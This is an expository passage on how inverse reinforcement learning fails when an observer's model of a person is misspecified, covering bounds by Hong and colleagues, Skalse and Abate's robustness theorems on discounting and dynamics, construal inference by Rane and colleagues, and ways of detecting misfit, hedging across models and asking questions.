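If D is 0.02 and c is 0.5, the estimate is typically within about 0.28 of the truth. If people with different wants behave almost alike, so that c is only 0.005, the same D allows an error of 2.8. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the allowed error requires cutting D to a quarter. The condition can also fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze where going up is best when a certain reward is low or high, but not in between.

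They also bound D for particular biases, though these bounds can be too loose to use. For example, on a grid with five actions and rewards of up to 3, if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is really 0.97, the formula gives an upper bound of 500 on D.

The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated a person in three grids of 8 by 4 squares, where 30% of moves did not go as intended. The person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and the observer had to estimate what the goal was worth. As the person was made more short-sighted, or more confident that moves would go as intended, the error in the estimate grew less than proportionally with D. The same was true in Lunar Lander, the game that Reddy and colleagues used, where the observer had to estimate the position of the landing pad.

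They also recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimates of the landing pad's position improved steadily as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation. However, the imitation also served as the person being observed, so the observer's model was approaching an exact one by design. The observer also had to infer only a single number in all these experiments, which leaves far fewer ways to be wrong than inferring a person's values.

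### Which mistakes are harmless

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate set a stricter test, because they want a guarantee for every reward function a person might have. Let g be the rule by which a person's wants really produce behaviour, and f the rule that the observer assumes. The observer sees the policy g(R₂) and settles on a reward function R₁ that would produce the same policy under f. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call f *ε-robust* to g if

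f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

for all R₁ and R₂. (They add that f and g must differ, that f must be able to produce every policy that g can, and that any two reward functions which f can't tell apart must also be within ε.)

The distance d compares how two reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if they rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's would be misleading. Two functions that differ only in scale represent the same preferences, and a tiny reward is numerically close to a tiny penalty even though they call for opposite actions.

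Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person still ranks every policy correctly, because a higher β has the same effect on choices as larger rewards. If the person departs from the Boltzmann model in any other way, the complete ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct.

If we need only the best policy, the person can safely depart from the model in many more ways. The Boltzmann model then works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, however strange her other mistakes. This doesn't cover a smoker who wants to quit but gives in more often than not. If the model assumes perfect behaviour, no departure is safe, even by this weaker standard.

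Wrong discounting is another matter. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results. Two years later they proved that nothing guarantees this. Their theorem covers any model whose predictions potential shaping leaves unchanged, which includes both the optimal and the Boltzmann models:

*If the observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the person's is γ₂ ≠ γ₁, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, in any environment where some choice of action affects what happens next.*

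It doesn't matter how close γ₁ and γ₂ are, or which discount factor we use to compare the rewards.

Suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 0, or first go to an evening class. The effort of the class is worth −35 to her, and one step later she gets a certificate worth 40. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the class is worth −35 + 0.9 × 40 = 1 overall, and she tends to go. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 must also make the class worth 1 to match her behaviour. If the observer values the certificate correctly, it will infer that the effort is worth −37, since −37 + 0.95 × 40 = 1. This error is small, but with her real discount factor the inferred rewards make the class worth −37 + 0.9 × 40 = −1, so going home would be best. Since this is her only choice, the true and inferred reward functions differ as much as they can in the behaviour they make optimal.

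A helper that kept the wrong discount factor would still send her to the class, because its two errors cancel. The errors no longer cancel if somebody corrects the discount factor, or if the helper plans with a different one because it treats her impatience as a mistake.

The case also shows how the theorem fits with the more hopeful results. If b is the value that the observer gives the certificate, the inferred rewards make the class worth 1 − (γ₁ − γ₂)b at her real discount factor. For factors of 0.95 and 0.9, this is negative once b is above 20. For 0.901 and 0.9, b has to be above 1,000, so she would have to give up nearly a thousand now for a thousand later and come out just 1 ahead. Such people fall under the theorem because it covers every possible reward function, and one bad pair is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate agree that their analysis is worst-case, and that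 ruling out some reward functions in advance could remove the bad pairs. So a small error in the discount factor is probably safe for most wants, and dangerous where large sacrifices now nearly balance large gains later, as they can when someone studies for years or saves for old age.

Mistakes about the effects of actions cause the same kind of failure. Suppose a woman is walking on ice, where each step is equally likely to go straight ahead, slip diagonally to one side, or slip diagonally to the other. She dislikes moving straight to the right (−1) but enjoys slipping diagonally to the right (2), and feels the reverse about moving left. A step to the right is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so she walks right. An observer who thinks the ground is dry will conclude that she likes moving straight to the right, when in fact she dislikes it. Skalse and Abate use a similar slippery grid,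 and prove that any error about the effects of actions, however small, breaks the guarantee for nearly all sensible models.

A similar result has been proved for small errors about the behaviour itself. With β = 1, someone who gains 0.01 in reward by choosing tea over coffee chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone who loses 0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time. The two have opposite preferences but behave almost identically. Mistaking one for the other does little harm if they really are close to indifferent, but the harm could grow if the observer applies the inferred reward function elsewhere.

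Skalse and Abate object that Hong's guarantee measures errors by subtracting parameters, assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, and depends on log-concavity, which nobody has shown to be typical. These are fair objections, though the experiments suggest that the worst cases are unusual. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that nobody has yet extended the theorem on discounting to people who discount hyperbolically.

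Two papers from 2026 give guarantees under narrower assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that some reward function close to the true one explains the person's behaviour. The machine can then use what it learns to do about as well as the person in new surroundings, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. This assumption suits a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the task, but there may be no reward function close to the true one that explains a heavy smoker's behaviour.

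*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers learning from comparisons when part of the world is hidden and the learner's model of it is inexact. Apart from the usual statistical error, its bound has the form

C₁ε/√ζ + C₂√ζ,

where ε is the resulting error in beliefs, ζ is the strength of a penalty that steadies the estimate, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The best choice of ζ brings this down to 2√(C₁C₂ε). As with Hong's bound, the learner has to cut its error about beliefs to a quarter to halve the error this allows in the rewards.

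### Features the person leaves out

An observer can know how the world works and still be wrong about which parts of it a person has in mind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistake about the options someone was choosing from can be catastrophic. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, make a related point about concepts. Someone who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the pavement may stand in the bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who assumes she knows the difference will conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

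A *construal* is a person's simplified picture of a situation. People leave things out because planning with every detail takes too much effort. The observer therefore infers the construal and the rewards together, as Baker and colleagues do with beliefs and desires. The mathematics is also close to Reddy and colleagues' model of false beliefs about what actions do, because each construal amounts to a simpler set of rules for how the world responds.

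Rane and colleagues give the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she treats every building as an obstacle, she goes to the restaurant. They turned this example into mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks, some of which had pale notches that people could walk through. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred pink but ignored the notches. She went to pink in the one maze where she could reach it without them, and to yellow in the other two.

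Suppose that a walker who thinks both goals are within reach picks her favourite 90% of the time. An observer who assumes that she sees the notches compares 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 for pink with 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 for yellow, and gives yellow a probability of 90%. If the observer instead thinks she is equally likely to see or ignore the notches, the probability that she prefers pink is 83%, because the two trips to yellow may only mean that she saw no way to pink. The full models produced the same pattern. The one that inferred only rewards gave yellow a high probability, while the one that also inferred the construal found that she preferred pink.

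Rane and colleagues then showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised that she could use the notches and which goal she preferred. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preferred goal correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the model that included construals and at 0.76 with the one that didn't, but each correlation is based on only four cases. The instructions had warned participants that walkers might miss the notches. Someone watching people in a real street gets no such warning, and the researchers accept that the features a person might overlook are far too numerous to list by hand.

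### Noticing, hedging and asking

An observer can watch for signs that no goal explains the behaviour well, such as a best explanation that requires a very low β. This happened when Alice finally did the task she had been putting off. Her whole record then fit the model without discounting only if she was very erratic, and the estimate of R returned to its starting value. That was a sensible response to a bad fit, but it came on the ninth day, and an assistant that had acted on the sixth day would already have stopped reminding her.

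The method fails if the model is too flexible. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational under some reward function, so an observer that allows all reward functions will never find that such a policy fits badly. To detect a bad fit, the observer has to restrict the possible rewards, and may exclude the right ones. The method also fails if the test for misfit is too strict. People's behaviour differs detectably from what the standard models generate, so with enough data a test for any misfit at all would always detect one, and an assistant that stopped whenever that happened would never do anything.

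Another precaution is to keep several models of the person and act in ways that make sense under most of them. Suppose a reminder annoys Alice by 0.1 if she doesn't care about the task and benefits her by 3 if she does. An assistant should then send it if the probability that she cares is more than about 3%. Each extra model takes more computation, and the conclusions become vaguer. This approach fails when all the models leave out the same thing, such as notches. It can also fail when one wrong model predicts slightly better every day, because Bayes' rule will soon give that model nearly all the weight, as it did with the student who seemed to love revision. The observer can set a minimum weight for each plausible model, but will then learn more slowly when one of them is right.

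The observer can also ask the person questions. The most useful are those on which the models disagree, such as whether Alice knew that she could walk through the building next to the bakery. Asking this also tells Alice about the route, so where she goes next is better evidence of what she likes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes targeted explanations as a way to recover from misaligned rewards. But questions take up people's time, and the observer can only ask about gaps it already suspects.

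People's answers need interpreting as well. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or is sure he would start again. If an assistant asks Bob whether he wants the treatment, he will say no. They mention proposals to rely instead on the choices people make after thinking hard, taking advice or trying the options, which may be closer to their values. But Bob might refuse to think about it, and the assistant would then need a model of him to predict what he would decide if he did.
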